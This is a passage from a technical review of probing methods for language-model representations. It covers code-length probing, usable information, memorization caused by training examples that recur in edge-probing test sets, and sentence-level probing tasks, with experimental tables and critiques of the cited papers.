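2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without a probe, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible labels.
3. Both train the same probe on the first block.
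4. Alice uses that probe's probabilities to send the labels of the second block.
5. Both train a probe on the first two blocks, Alice uses it to send the third, and so on to the end.

The total is

code length = *n*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(block *i* + 1),

where *n*₁ is the number of labels in the first block and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the correct labels of the next one. Voita and Titov ended their first block at 0.1 percent of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time. (They only calculated the length, and sent nothing.)

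An invented example has 1,600 training tokens and four possible labels. Representation A gives similar vectors to words with the same label, while representation B only identifies the word. After training on all the tokens, probes on both representations score 96 percent on a separate test set. The table shows the number of bits required with each representation.

| Block | Tokens | A, per label | A, total | B, per label | B, total |
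|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.8 | 180 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 1.4 | 280 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.8 | 320 |
| 5 | 800 | 0.2 | 160 | 0.2 | 160 |
| All | 1,600 | | 550 | | 1,140 |

By the last block the two need the same number of bits, but B's total code is about twice as long because its probe had to be trained on most words before it could label them. Zhang and Bowman had found the same difference by training probes on 1 percent of the data. Online coding adds up the loss over many training-set sizes, so a researcher doesn't have to pick one.

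In variational coding, Voita and Titov's other method, Alice sends the probe itself, as a probability distribution over its weights rather than as exact values. The number of bits this takes depends on how far the distribution is from one that she and Bob agreed on beforehand. Weights that need little precision take few bits, and training removes units that take more bits than they save.

### Real labels, random labels and random layers

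Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data and control task. The table gives the results for an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Online code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real tags | Code, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
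| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

From the embeddings, the probe predicted random labels more accurately than real tags, but the code for the random labels was 75 percent longer. The real tags were much easier to learn, but harder to predict perfectly because some words have more than one. The variational code led to the same conclusion. When the probe was given first-layer representations, training reduced its two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random labels.

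Voita and Titov repeated this with ten probe sizes. On the embeddings, accuracy was higher for random labels at eight of the ten sizes, while the code was always shorter for real tags. They concluded that code length, unlike selectivity, doesn't require a search for the right probe. That holds for the real tags, whose online code on the embeddings stayed between 163,000 and 173,000 bits. For random labels it ranged from 275,000 to 438,000 bits, so the difference in code length between real tags and random labels still depended on the probe.

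They then used edge probing to compare ELMo with a copy that kept the trained embeddings but had random matrices in the layers above. In edge probing, a probe predicts a label for a span of words, or a pair of spans, from their activations alone. The table shows four of the seven tasks, with accuracy in percent followed by the length of the online code in thousands of bits.

| Task | Embeddings | First layer, random | First layer, trained |
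|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 / 462 | 95.7 / 294 | 97.8 / 192 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9 / 1,149 | 77.6 / 1,081 | 86.4 / 570 |
| Semantic role | 81.1 / 381 | 84.4 / 365 | 91.9 / 212 |
| Coreference | 89.9 / 60 | 90.7 / 65 | 92.9 / 51 |

The trained layer had the shortest code on all seven tasks. For part of speech, the random layer's code was about 50 percent longer, although accuracy differed by only 2.1 points. But accuracy looks more informative when expressed as an error rate, which was 4.3 percent for the random layer and 2.2 percent for the trained one. ELMo's embeddings provide stronger evidence for code length, because there the two measures gave opposite rankings and the ranking by accuracy was wrong.

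Using code length doesn't remove shared words either. Memorizing them lengthens the code, mainly when a word first appears, and later occurrences add little. The random labels on ELMo's embeddings took about 0.32 bits per token, compared with 5.5 bits for sending one of 45 tags without a probe. So a probe that memorizes can still produce a short code if the words repeat often enough. The added length also depends on how easily the probe can recognize a word. ELMo's first layer had a shorter code than the second for the real tags, but also for the random labels, so part of its advantage may come from easier memorization. On data without repeated examples there is less memorization to measure, and code length may reveal little that accuracy doesn't.

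### Information that a probe can use

The main reply to mutual-information probing is that most researchers never wanted to measure the total amount of information. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) compare an encrypted document with its plain text. Both contain the same information about the document's topic, but only the plain text is useful to a reader without the key. A network can similarly make the information in a sentence easier to use. They concluded that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing, whereas the 2020 paper had concluded that probing was poorly founded.

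They built on Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. This theory restricts the predictor to a family *V*, such as all linear probes. *H*ᵥ(*T* | *R*) is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach from *R*, and *H*ᵥ(*T*) is the lowest it can reach without *R*. The usable information is

*I*ᵥ(*R* → *T*) = *H*ᵥ(*T*) − *H*ᵥ(*T* | *R*).

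If *V* contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Suppose two numbers are each 1 or −1 at random, and a word is a noun if they are equal and a verb if they differ. The pair contains 1 bit about the label, but a linear probe can use none of it. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, a linear probe can use the full bit. Alain and Bengio saw this in their image network, where probe error was lower in deeper layers even though those layers had no new information.

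*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies usable information to comparisons between representations. Usable information is defined for a chosen family of probes, so a linear probe's low score is evidence about linear encoding, not a failed estimate of the total information in the representation. It measures the best result the family can reach, but not how many examples that takes. Since real probes learn from limited data, words shared between the training and test sets can raise an estimate of usable information just as they raise accuracy.

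Hewitt and colleagues used the theory to improve on subtracting a baseline score, which can miss what a representation adds. For example, a representation that encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words would score below static vectors, even though it contains exactly what they lack. Conditional probing instead trains one probe on the static vector and the activation together, and another on the static vector with zeros in place of the activation. The difference in their losses measures what the activation adds.

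For 17 part-of-speech tags on ELMo, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the first layer's advantage came from information already in the embeddings, which partly confirms Hewitt and Liang's explanation. In RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, part-of-speech information beyond the embeddings also lasted into deeper layers than subtraction had indicated. For named entities and sentiment, the trend across layers was the same with both methods.

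Comparing a probe given only a word's static vector with one also given the activation is probably the best of these measures for handling words shared between the training and test sets. Both probes can memorize a word's usual tag from its static vector, so most of the benefit of memorizing should cancel, but not all of it, because the probe with the activation has twice as many useful inputs and may memorize more. It can also memorize combinations of neighboring words, which the static vector doesn't contain.

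Pimentel and Cotterell, two members of the 2020 team, also revised their position. Their paper *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information relative to a learner that has seen a certain number of labeled examples. The measure starts at zero. As the number of examples grows, it approaches usable information, or mutual information if the learner's family of models includes the true probabilities. It can also be negative. With very few examples, BERT's long vectors caused the learner to overfit and predict labels worse than a learner that ignored the vectors. Pimentel and Cotterell wrote that their earlier analysis had covered only the case of unlimited data, where there is no point in using a trained network.

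### Simple probes, strong probes and the amount of data

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argued in *Pareto Probing* that choosing the simplest probe leads to a result as absurd as choosing the strongest, which measures only the sentence. When they limited the size of a linear probe's weights severely enough, one-hot vectors beat BERT on part of speech in all five languages they tested. A very simple probe can use little besides word identity, and one-hot vectors provide that in the form easiest for it to use. Even a lookup table built from the training labels was right for 86 percent of English words and 87 percent of Finnish ones.

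Pimentel and colleagues proposed plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes and comparing the best trade-offs that each representation allows. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors did better than BERT on part of speech at every level of complexity. They attributed this result to the task and called for harder ones, such as finding the head of every word in a sentence. On that task, BERT was clearly ahead in four of the five languages, but not in Marathi.

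They also objected that code length depends on assumptions about which probes are simple. In variational coding, the distribution Alice and Bob agree on determines how many bits it takes to encode each set of weights, so a researcher could choose a distribution that favors a particular result. Online coding avoids this choice, but the researcher still has to choose the architecture and the training procedure.

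The ranking of representations can also depend on the size of the dataset, a more practical problem that Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) report in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. Of ELMo's three layers, the static embedding layer had the shortest part-of-speech code with 461 labeled examples but by far the longest with 474,838, when the first layer had the shortest. A probe learns quickly from static vectors but soon stops improving, so a small dataset favors them.

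Whitney and colleagues suggested fixing a target loss and counting the examples a probe needs to reach it. For a loss of 0.1, the probe needed about 238,000 examples on the first layer and about 475,000 on the second, and it never reached the target on the embeddings. With only 461 examples, the method indicates insufficient data instead of selecting a best representation. The count still depends on the probe and on how often words repeat, since a probe can memorize most of a small vocabulary from fewer examples.

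Belinkov recommends measuring a probe's complexity to find out how easy a property is to extract. He also cites a 2021 study in which Charles Lovering and colleagues found that the easier a property was to extract, as measured by code length, the more a model's predictions tended to be consistent with it.

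## Repeated examples in seventeen standard probing datasets

Control tasks and code length try to account for memorization in a probe's score without changing its test set. A researcher can also find and remove the test items that a probe could answer by remembering its training data. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) does this for 17 datasets from two widely used probing suites.

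### Probing spans and pairs of spans

The first suite comes from Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?* They designed edge probing so that a single kind of probe could handle many kinds of annotation. It treats each annotation as a separate "edge", which consists of one or two spans of words and a label. The invented sentence "Marie Curie left Warsaw because she wanted to study" illustrates their eight tasks:

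| Task | What the probe receives | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | *left* | past-tense verb |
| Type of phrase | *wanted to study* | verb phrase |
| Named entity | *Marie Curie* | person |
| Dependency | *she*, *wanted* | subject |
| Semantic role | *left*, *Marie Curie* | the one who leaves |
| Proto-roles | *left*, *Curie* | aware of the event, exists afterwards |
| Coreference | *Marie Curie*, *she* | same person |
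| Relation | *Curie*, *Warsaw* | entity and its origin |

The frozen encoder processes the whole sentence, but the probe receives only the vectors inside the given spans. An attention layer merges the vectors of each span into one, using learned weights for each word. An MLP then predicts the label from that vector, or from two such vectors joined end to end. Annotators supply the spans, so the probe labels names and phrases without having to find them.

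Restricting the probe to the span is meant to show what the span's vectors contain about the rest of the sentence. Ray Choudhury and Kalra give the example "The Met is closing soon", where a reader can tell from *the* and *is* that *Met* is a museum and not the past tense of *meet*. A probe that labels *Met* a noun from its vector alone seems to be using information about those neighboring words, but it may just have memorized *Met* from its training data.

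To measure how well a probe could do without context, Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on static word vectors. Using ELMo's contextual vectors instead raised the F1 score from 90.4 to 96.7 for parts of speech and from 92.0 to 95.6 for named entities. The gains were larger for types of phrase (69.1 to 84.6) and relations (55.7 to 77.8). Adding the static vectors of just one neighboring word on each side closed 72 percent of the average gap between static vectors and full ELMo. For relations, an unordered list of the words in the sentence closed more than 70 percent of the gap, since a word like *caused* indicates the relation.

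Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) published the second suite in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*. The suite uses linear probes on single words and pairs of words, and includes two versions of the dependency task. In dependency classification, the probe receives a word and its head and predicts the relation between them. In dependency prediction, it receives two words and predicts whether one is the head of the other. For every true pair, Liu and colleagues made a false one by replacing the head with a random word from the sentence, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

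They wrote that if a simple model can predict a property from the vectors, one can reasonably conclude that the vectors encode it. Repeated test items weaken that conclusion. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) still uses the format, representing each span by the vector of its first token.

### Probe scores that hardly changed

Ray Choudhury had come across the problem in earlier work on whether BERT learns grammar when it learns to answer questions. In *Can Edge Probing Tasks Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* (2021), Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein trained BERT further on several sets of questions and then repeated four edge probing tasks, but the scores hardly changed.

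The clearest case was Quoref, a set of questions that readers can usually answer only by working out what a pronoun refers to. BERT had an F1 score of 69.5 when the team trained all its weights on Quoref, but 10.2 when they froze BERT and trained only an output layer. Yet a coreference probe scored 83.1 on the fully trained BERT and 81.7 on the frozen one.

The team suspected that the probing datasets repeated training examples in their test sets, so it built a lookup table to check. If a span or pair of spans occurred in the training set, the table returned its training label. Otherwise it drew a random label, with common labels more likely. On OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus, the table scored 88.7 percent on parts of speech, 73.3 on named entities and 44.5 on semantic roles. Probes on BERT scored 96.1, 93.1 and 81.1 on the same tasks.

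On coreference, the table scored 78.1 and BERT only 81.2. Most pairs in that dataset do not corefer, and answering "no" every time scores 78.3. This result therefore reflects that imbalance more than memorization.

The lookup table also helped explain the stable scores. Ray Choudhury and colleagues called a test item easy if the table got it right and hard otherwise. The version of BERT that had lost the most accuracy on named entities was 4.8 points worse on easy items and 12.5 points worse on hard ones. Because most items were easy, much of the damage was not visible in the overall score. The split did not show the same pattern on coreference, where the team saw a clear change only after separating the "yes" pairs from the "no" pairs.

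### How many test items repeat

Ray Choudhury and Kalra extended this analysis to 17 datasets covering ten tasks. They treated a test item as repeated if the same span, or the same pair of spans, occurred in the training set, whatever the rest of the sentence was. They defined three ways of answering such an item from memory:

- **Exact recall.** The item has only one label in the training set, and the probe repeats it.
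- **Label frequency.** The item has several labels in the training set. *Google*, for example, may be an organization in one sentence and a search engine, which has no entity label, in another. The probe picks among these labels according to how often each occurred.
- **Uniform guessing.** The probe picks a label with equal probabilities. This serves as a baseline for the label-frequency rule.

The table gives the share of test items that exact recall gets right in eight of the datasets.

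| Dataset | What the probe receives | Training items | Exact recall, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes, part of speech | one word | 2,070,382 | 98.06 |
| Penn Treebank, part of speech | one word | 950,028 | 97.11 |
| English Web Treebank, part of speech | one word | 204,607 | 89.73 |
| OntoNotes, named entities | a name | 128,738 | 70.53 |
| Penn Treebank, dependency prediction | two words | 1,820,225 | 68.04 |
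| English Web Treebank, dependency prediction | two words | 383,462 | 42.44 |
| OntoNotes, semantic roles | a verb and a phrase | 598,983 | 32.07 |
| SemEval, relations | two nouns or noun phrases | 8,000 | 3.35 |

Single words repeat far more often than pairs, and larger training sets contain more of the test items. So the same task can have very different amounts of overlap in different corpora. A larger training set usually makes a probe's score more reliable, but here it also increases the number of test answers the probe can memorize.

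The part-of-speech figures are too high to fit the strict definition of exact recall. In their textbook chapter *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report that 55 percent of the word tokens in the *Wall Street Journal* corpus belong to words with more than one tag. So only about half of the Penn Treebank's test tokens could have a single label in training, but the reported share is 97.11 percent.

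The figures make more sense if an item counts as repeated whenever the training set contains the same word with the correct tag, even if the word also has other tags there. They would then be an upper limit on accuracy from memory, the score of a probe that always picked the right tag from those it had memorized. A real lookup table has to select a tag without access to the correct answer, which is why the earlier one scored 88.7 percent on OntoNotes and not 98. Always choosing a word's most frequent tag scores about 92 percent on the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Jurafsky and Martin.

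### Removing the repeated items

A probe may not rely on the repeated items in a dataset. To test whether it does, Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained probes on the full training sets, then compared their accuracy on the full test set with their accuracy on the test items that exact recall gets wrong. They made separate filtered sets for the other two rules.

They used BERT, RoBERTa and versions of both with entirely random weights. For each item, they averaged the top-layer vectors of all the words in the span. If an item had two spans, they then averaged the two results. The probes were either linear or MLPs with one hidden layer of 1,024 units.

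The paper reports accuracy on the filtered sets, which exclude the items that exact recall gets right, and the percentage drop relative to the original accuracy. The original accuracy can be calculated from these two figures. On the English Web Treebank, for example, BERT with a linear probe scored 79.74 percent after a drop of 15.51 percent, so its original accuracy was 79.74 / (1 − 0.1551), or 94.4 percent. The table gives BERT's accuracy followed by that of its untrained version.

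| Dataset | Linear, before filtering | Linear, after | MLP, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Web Treebank, part of speech | 94.4 / 63.5 | 79.74 / 25.93 | 79.93 / 31.48 |
| Penn Treebank, part of speech | 96.8 / 66.0 | 83.33 / 24.79 | 84.31 / 48.84 |
| OntoNotes, part of speech | 96.5 / 62.1 | 81.62 / 17.43 | 82.98 / 27.98 |
| OntoNotes, named entities | 92.9 / 50.7 | 87.95 / 35.83 | 84.55 / 38.53 |
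| OntoNotes, semantic roles | 73.3 / 51.0 | 67.79 / 44.45 | 80.26 / 51.06 |
| SemEval, relations | 56.2 / 22.6 | 55.10 / 22.39 | 65.04 / 26.01 |
| English Web Treebank, dependency prediction | 69.7 / 66.4 | 66.54 / 62.66 | 79.26 / 72.65 |
| Penn Treebank, dependency prediction | 68.9 / 66.3 | 64.45 / 63.14 | 86.72 / 80.05 |
| Definite Pronoun Resolution | 50.6 / 50.2 | 48.37 / 49.70 | 59.94 / 49.70 |

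On the part-of-speech datasets, filtering reduced the untrained BERT's accuracy by 41 to 72 percent, but the trained model's by only 13 to 16 percent. RoBERTa's results were similar. On the filtered English Web Treebank, a linear probe scored 83.71 percent on RoBERTa and 24.61 percent on its untrained version. The untrained encoders lost more than the trained ones on 11 of the 17 datasets, including all those for parts of speech, named entities and dependency classification. Ray Choudhury and Kalra concluded that probes rely more on memory when the encoder is untrained, which seems right because untrained vectors give a probe little else to use.

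They also concluded that repeated items largely explain why earlier studies got similar scores from trained and untrained encoders. Their own results don't support this well, because their untrained encoders scored far below the trained ones even before filtering. On the English Web Treebank, the gap was 31 points before filtering and 54 after. On semantic roles it hardly changed, and on SemEval, where only 3.35 percent of the items repeat, it was about 33 points both before and after.

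The earlier studies probably found smaller gaps between trained and untrained models because they used different baselines. Ray Choudhury and Kalra compare their results with those of Voita and Titov, whose random ELMo was only 1.5 points behind the trained model on named entities. That random ELMo kept its trained word embeddings, which already group similar words together. Zhang and Bowman's encoder was entirely untrained and still came close on parts of speech, but it was a two-layer LSTM, while BERT has 12 transformer layers.

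The untrained BERT seems to have made it difficult for a linear probe even to remember words. Based on the figures above, the probe was right on only about 68 percent of the English Web Treebank items that exact recall gets right. A probe that could recognize the word could have got most of these items right, so this probe must often have failed to recognize it.

### Where the gap was small or absent

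With a linear probe for dependency prediction, BERT scored only 3.9 points higher than its untrained version on the filtered English Web Treebank and 1.3 points higher on the filtered Penn Treebank. RoBERTa scored 63.93 percent on the Penn Treebank, slightly below its untrained version's 64.20 percent.

This may have more to do with the probe's input than with the encoders. If *a* and *b* are the vectors of the two words, a linear probe on their average computes

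*w* · (*a* + *b*)/2 = (*w* · *a*)/2 + (*w* · *b*)/2,

plus a constant. Each word adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the other word is, so the probe can't check whether the two belong together. Every dependent word also occurs in one true pair and one false pair, which makes it useless as a clue by itself. All the probe can learn is which words tend to be heads. Verbs often are, and *the* and commas hardly ever are. An untrained encoder that preserves some word identity is enough for that, and it would explain why all the linear scores are in the sixties.

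Liu and colleagues had avoided this by giving their linear probe both vectors and their elementwise product, which lets it measure how well two words match. An MLP can also combine the two words, although its input is still only their average. With MLPs, BERT was ahead by 6.6 and 6.7 points on the two filtered datasets. The difference is real but modest, and the untrained encoder still scored 80 percent on the filtered Penn Treebank, so much of the task can be solved without a trained encoder.

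Definite Pronoun Resolution contains sentences such as "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", where the probe must decide whether *they* refers to the characters or the audiences. Linear probes scored about 50 percent on every encoder, which is no better than guessing. With an MLP, BERT reached 59.94 percent and RoBERTa only 51.63. The filtered test set has fewer than 700 items, so a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Tenney and colleagues also found this task hard, with ELMo scoring 53.5, slightly below its own static vectors.

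On OntoNotes coreference, the linear probes' accuracy rose after filtering for all four encoders, because 78 percent of the test pairs have the answer "no" and a probe can score well by favoring it. Ray Choudhury and Kalra therefore resampled the data so that both answers were equally common. On the balanced data, BERT scored 70.53 percent with a linear probe and 85.91 with an MLP, compared with 60.41 and 73.09 for its untrained version.

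### What the remaining items measure

Filtering leaves about 2,600 of the English Web Treebank's 25,097 part-of-speech test items and about 4,100 of the 212,121 in OntoNotes. These unusual items are either words missing from the training set or familiar words whose part of speech the training labels don't determine. BERT's 79.74 percent therefore doesn't estimate its accuracy on ordinary text, where the same probe scored 94.4 percent.

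BERT's loss of 15 points also doesn't measure how much its probe had memorized, because the words left after filtering are harder to tag anyway. Some of them may be annotation errors, which tend to survive filtering because a word with a wrong tag is unlikely to have the same tag in the training set. Human accuracy on English part-of-speech tagging is about 97 percent, so where filtering leaves only 2 or 3 percent of the items, errors could make up a good share of them. Rosa and colleagues' comparison of seen and unseen words is a better measure of memorization.

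If exact recall does count every word that occurred in training with the correct tag, the filter also penalizes memorization. Suppose that *saw* is always a verb in the training set but a noun in one test sentence. The filter keeps that item, and a probe that has memorized *saw* as a verb will get it wrong. A probe that relied only on perfect memorization would get every familiar word in the filtered set wrong and could score only by guessing at the new ones. So the untrained encoders' scores of 17 to 26 percent with linear probes on parts of speech partly result from how Ray Choudhury and Kalra chose the items, and the 54-point gap exaggerates the difference between the encoders.

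BERT's 80 percent, though, is good evidence that its vectors contain something more general than word identity, because the probe usually labeled words correctly even though it had never seen them or had seen them only with other tags. An untrained encoder also mixes neighboring words into each vector, but a probe could make little use of them. Separate scores for new words and for familiar words with new tags would have made the result easier to interpret, and so would testing a version of BERT that kept its trained embeddings.

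### Whether code length is still needed

Ray Choudhury and Kalra go on to argue that code-length probes may be unnecessary on large datasets. They start from a standard approximation for the shortest code that a family of models allows:

code length ≈ *L* + (*p*/2) log *n*.

Here *L* is the number of bits needed to send the labels with the best-fitting model in the family, *p* is the number of parameters, and *n* is the number of labeled items. The second term is the penalty for the model's complexity. A researcher who compares two encoders uses the same kind of probe and the same labels, so *p* and *n* are the same for both encoders. From this they conclude that code length doesn't depend on which encoder supplied the vectors, as long as *n* is large.

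But the formula makes only the second term equal across encoders with vectors of the same length. The first term, *L*, depends on how well the probe can predict the labels from the vectors, which is what probing is supposed to measure. A linear probe from BERT's 768 numbers to the 48 part-of-speech tags in OntoNotes has 36,912 parameters. With 2,070,382 training items, the complexity term is about 387,000 bits for any encoder with 768-number vectors. If the average loss were 0.1 bits per word on one encoder and 1 bit on another (invented figures), *L* would be about 207,000 bits for the first and 2,070,000 for the second, and the total code would be roughly four times as long for the second.

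A weaker version of the argument does follow from the formula. If the complexity term is always the same, code length ranks encoders exactly as *L* does, so a researcher could compare the probes' losses without computing a code.

Even this requires the approximation to hold for real probes, and Voita and Titov's results suggest that it does not. The approximation gives real part-of-speech tags and random labels the same complexity term, but in their experiments on the same ELMo vectors, the part of the code length that describes the model was several times larger for the random labels. Voita and Titov's probes were MLPs, while Ray Choudhury and Kalra justify the approximation by describing edge probing classifiers as simple linear models, although half of Ray Choudhury and Kalra's own probes were also MLPs.

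Their experiments show that plain accuracy is enough to tell a trained BERT from one with entirely random weights on most of these tasks, both before and after filtering. Code length is more useful when accuracies are close, as they were for Voita and Titov's trained and random ELMo on OntoNotes parts of speech, the largest of the 17 datasets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say they don't intend a general criticism of information-theoretic probing.

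## Sentence-level tasks that share no target words

Filtering a finished dataset leaves a small and unusual set of test items. A researcher can instead build the dataset so that the words that carry the property in training differ from those that carry it in test. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) did this for several of its ten tasks, which give the probe one vector for a whole sentence.

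The sentences come from a corpus of books, are 5 to 28 words long, and were labeled by an automatic parser. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training the probe, 10,000 for choosing its settings and 10,000 for testing, with the same number of sentences for each label.

| Group | Task | What the probe predicts | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Length | one of six length ranges | – |
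| Surface | Word content | which of 1,000 medium-frequency words the sentence contains | exactly one of them per sentence |
| Syntactic | Word order | whether two adjacent words are the wrong way round | – |
| Syntactic | Tree depth | the depth of the parse tree, from 5 to 12 | depth unrelated to length |
| Syntactic | Top phrases | the sequence of phrases at the top of the tree (20 classes) | – |
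| Semantic | Tense | whether the main verb is past or present | no shared target verbs |
| Semantic | Subject number | whether the main subject is singular or plural | no shared target nouns |
| Semantic | Object number | whether the direct object is singular or plural | no shared target nouns |
| Semantic | Odd word out | whether one noun or verb is a random replacement | no shared replacements; similarly common word pairs |
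| Semantic | Clause order | whether two joined clauses are in reverse order | clauses balanced in length |

Tense and number count as semantic here because a model that takes whole words as input has no access to endings such as *-ed* or *-s* and has to rely on what the sentence describes.

In the tense task, if *whistled* is the main verb of a test sentence, it is never the main verb of a training sentence. The French translation study split its vocabulary in a similar way, but here the rule covers only the target word in each sentence, so the other words can appear in both sets. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) applies the suite to language models layer by layer, with training and test sets of the same size.

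### Answers from the rest of the sentence

Conneau and colleagues also trained a Naive Bayes classifier that used only weighted word counts. It scored 77.7 percent on tense, where guessing would score 50. Since the target verbs did not appear in the training data, only the other words in a sentence could help it. The words it associated most strongly with the past were other past-tense verbs, such as *sensed*, *lied* and *announced*. Most sentences keep to one tense, and in 95.2 percent of the test sentences the main verb has the sentence's most common tense.

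In the invented test sentence "She whistled while he washed the car", the main verb, *whistled*, is absent from the classifier's training data. But suppose *washed* occurred in 80 training sentences labeled "past" and 5 labeled "present". If the two labels are equally common, *washed* alone makes "past" 16 times as likely as "present". If the other words are neutral, the classifier gives "past" a probability of 16/17, or 94 percent, and gets the right answer without any information about the main verb. It would also answer "past" for "She says he washed and waxed the car", where the main verb, *says*, is in the present, but such sentences are rare.

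The 95.2 percent must include sentences with only one tensed verb, where no other verb can indicate the answer. That may be one reason word counts scored well below 95 percent.

The table shows the percentage scores of several methods on the three tasks with new target words. The last row gives the score of a rule that always chooses the most common tense or number in the sentence.

| Method | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
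|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 77.7 | 68.9 | 64.0 |
| Average of static word vectors | 89.1 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| Untrained LSTM encoder | 89.2 | 85.8 | 81.9 |
| LSTM encoder trained to translate into French | 89.5 | 90.3 | 89.1 |
| Majority within the sentence | 95.2 | 75.9 | 78.7 |

An average of word vectors keeps no record of order, so it can't show which verb is the main one. It still came within 0.4 points of the trained encoder on tense. A tense score of about 90 percent is therefore very weak evidence that a sentence vector singles out the main verb. (The labels aren't perfect either. When one of the researchers checked 200 of the tense labels, only 85 percent were right.)

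The number tasks provide better evidence. The trained encoder beat the average by 8 to 9 points and the majority rule by more than 10. But on subject number the average also beat the majority rule, so it must contain information beyond whether most nouns are singular or plural, perhaps from verbs such as *was* and *were*, which agree with the subject.

Keeping target words apart can also push a score below chance. The word-count classifier scored 38.0 percent on the odd-word-out task, probably because no word occurs as a replacement in both training and test. If *spoonful* was a replacement in training, the classifier learned to treat it as a sign of a modified sentence, but in the test set *spoonful* can only be an original word. The memorized cue then leads to wrong answers, so a low score on such a split doesn't mean that the classifier memorized nothing.

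### Neighboring words inside a single vector

The word-count classifier received every word in the sentence, but a probe on one word's vector receives only that vector. Researchers have therefore often assumed that the probe can't work out grammar from the surrounding words. *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) challenged this assumption by measuring how accurately those words can be recovered from BERT and ELMo vectors.

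The task, from Zhang and Bowman, was to name a word some positions away, but here it was not restricted to medium-frequency words. The probe was an MLP with 64 hidden units, trained on 43,124 tokens from an English treebank, and it chose among 8,282 word types. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Word to identify | ELMo, static vectors | ELMo, best layer | BERT, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
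| Next word | 12.1 | 43.7 | 62.3 |
| Previous word | 11.3 | 43.9 | 51.2 |
| Two positions away | 7.6 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| Three positions away | 5.6 | 12.8 | 14.7 |

Even a static vector allows some correct guesses, because certain words, such as *of* and *the*, often occur together. Contextual vectors score much higher, and that difference must come from the actual sentence. These scores also understate what a grammar probe could use, since guessing *dog* instead of *dogs* counts as an error but would be almost as useful for finding a part of speech.

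From this, Kunz and Kuhlmann formulated the context-only hypothesis: the probe learns its task using only the identities of the neighboring words. They proposed treating it like a null hypothesis, which researchers must reject before concluding that the vectors encode linguistic structure.

They argued that none of the usual baselines can rule out that the probe learns the task from neighboring words. Random word vectors and control tasks only test whether the probe can memorize, and static vectors contain no information about neighbors. An untrained network does mix in that information, but a trained one may preserve it in a form the probe can use more easily, without representing any grammar. Limiting the probe's size or training data doesn't rule this out either, because there is no theory of how small a probe must be before it can't learn a given task itself.

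Kunz and Kuhlmann's own experiments with restricted probes illustrate this last problem. The probes had to label the dependency relation between two words, or decide whether one word was the head of the other. Kunz and Kuhlmann reduced the probes' hidden layer from 64 units to 1, and the training set from 4,096 examples to 64. If BERT's middle layers encoded these relations in an easily readable form, their advantage over its static layer should have grown as the probe became weaker. Instead, the static layer did better than layer 6 when trained on up to 1,024 examples for labels and up to 512 for heads. With very few hidden units, the two layers scored about the same.

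The probes seemed to learn the easiest relations first, such as the one between *the* and its noun, and *the* is easier to recognize from a static vector. Vector length also mattered, since ELMo's static vectors have 512 numbers and its contextual ones 1,024. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each static vector to a copy of itself, which adds no information, the static vectors overtook the first contextual layer for training sets of up to 2,048 examples. With all the data, the first layer was ahead by 85.7 percent to 72.9 on relation labels, so a comparison at one small training size can be misleading.

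The hypothesis also offers another explanation for the well-known pattern that lower layers do best on parts of speech and middle layers on syntax. A part of speech depends mostly on adjacent words, while syntactic relations often span longer distances. In BERT, adjacent words were easiest to recover from layers 2 and 3, and more distant words from layers 5 and 6.

These results show that a probe could work from neighboring words, but not that it does. Kunz and Kuhlmann did not train a probe on the neighbors' identities alone, which would have shown how much those identities can explain. Tenney and colleagues had earlier run a similar experiment, adding one neighbor on each side to their static vectors. Their results suggest that neighbors account for most of what context adds on such tasks.

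The hypothesis is also very hard to reject, because the words of a sentence and their order largely determine its grammar. A probe that could recover all the words and their order could in principle learn any of these tasks. The important question is how much the probe has to learn. Neighbor identity alone doesn't easily explain why, with few labels, probes did so much better on parts of speech with Zhang and Bowman's language model than with an untrained encoder, even though probes could identify neighboring words more accurately from the untrained encoder.

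### Why a better split can't remove redundancy

Dividing the data better can remove overlap between the training and test sets, but it can't remove redundancy, which comes from the language itself. In "The dogs were barking", both *dogs* and *were* mark the subject as plural, and they will do so in any corpus, however it is split.

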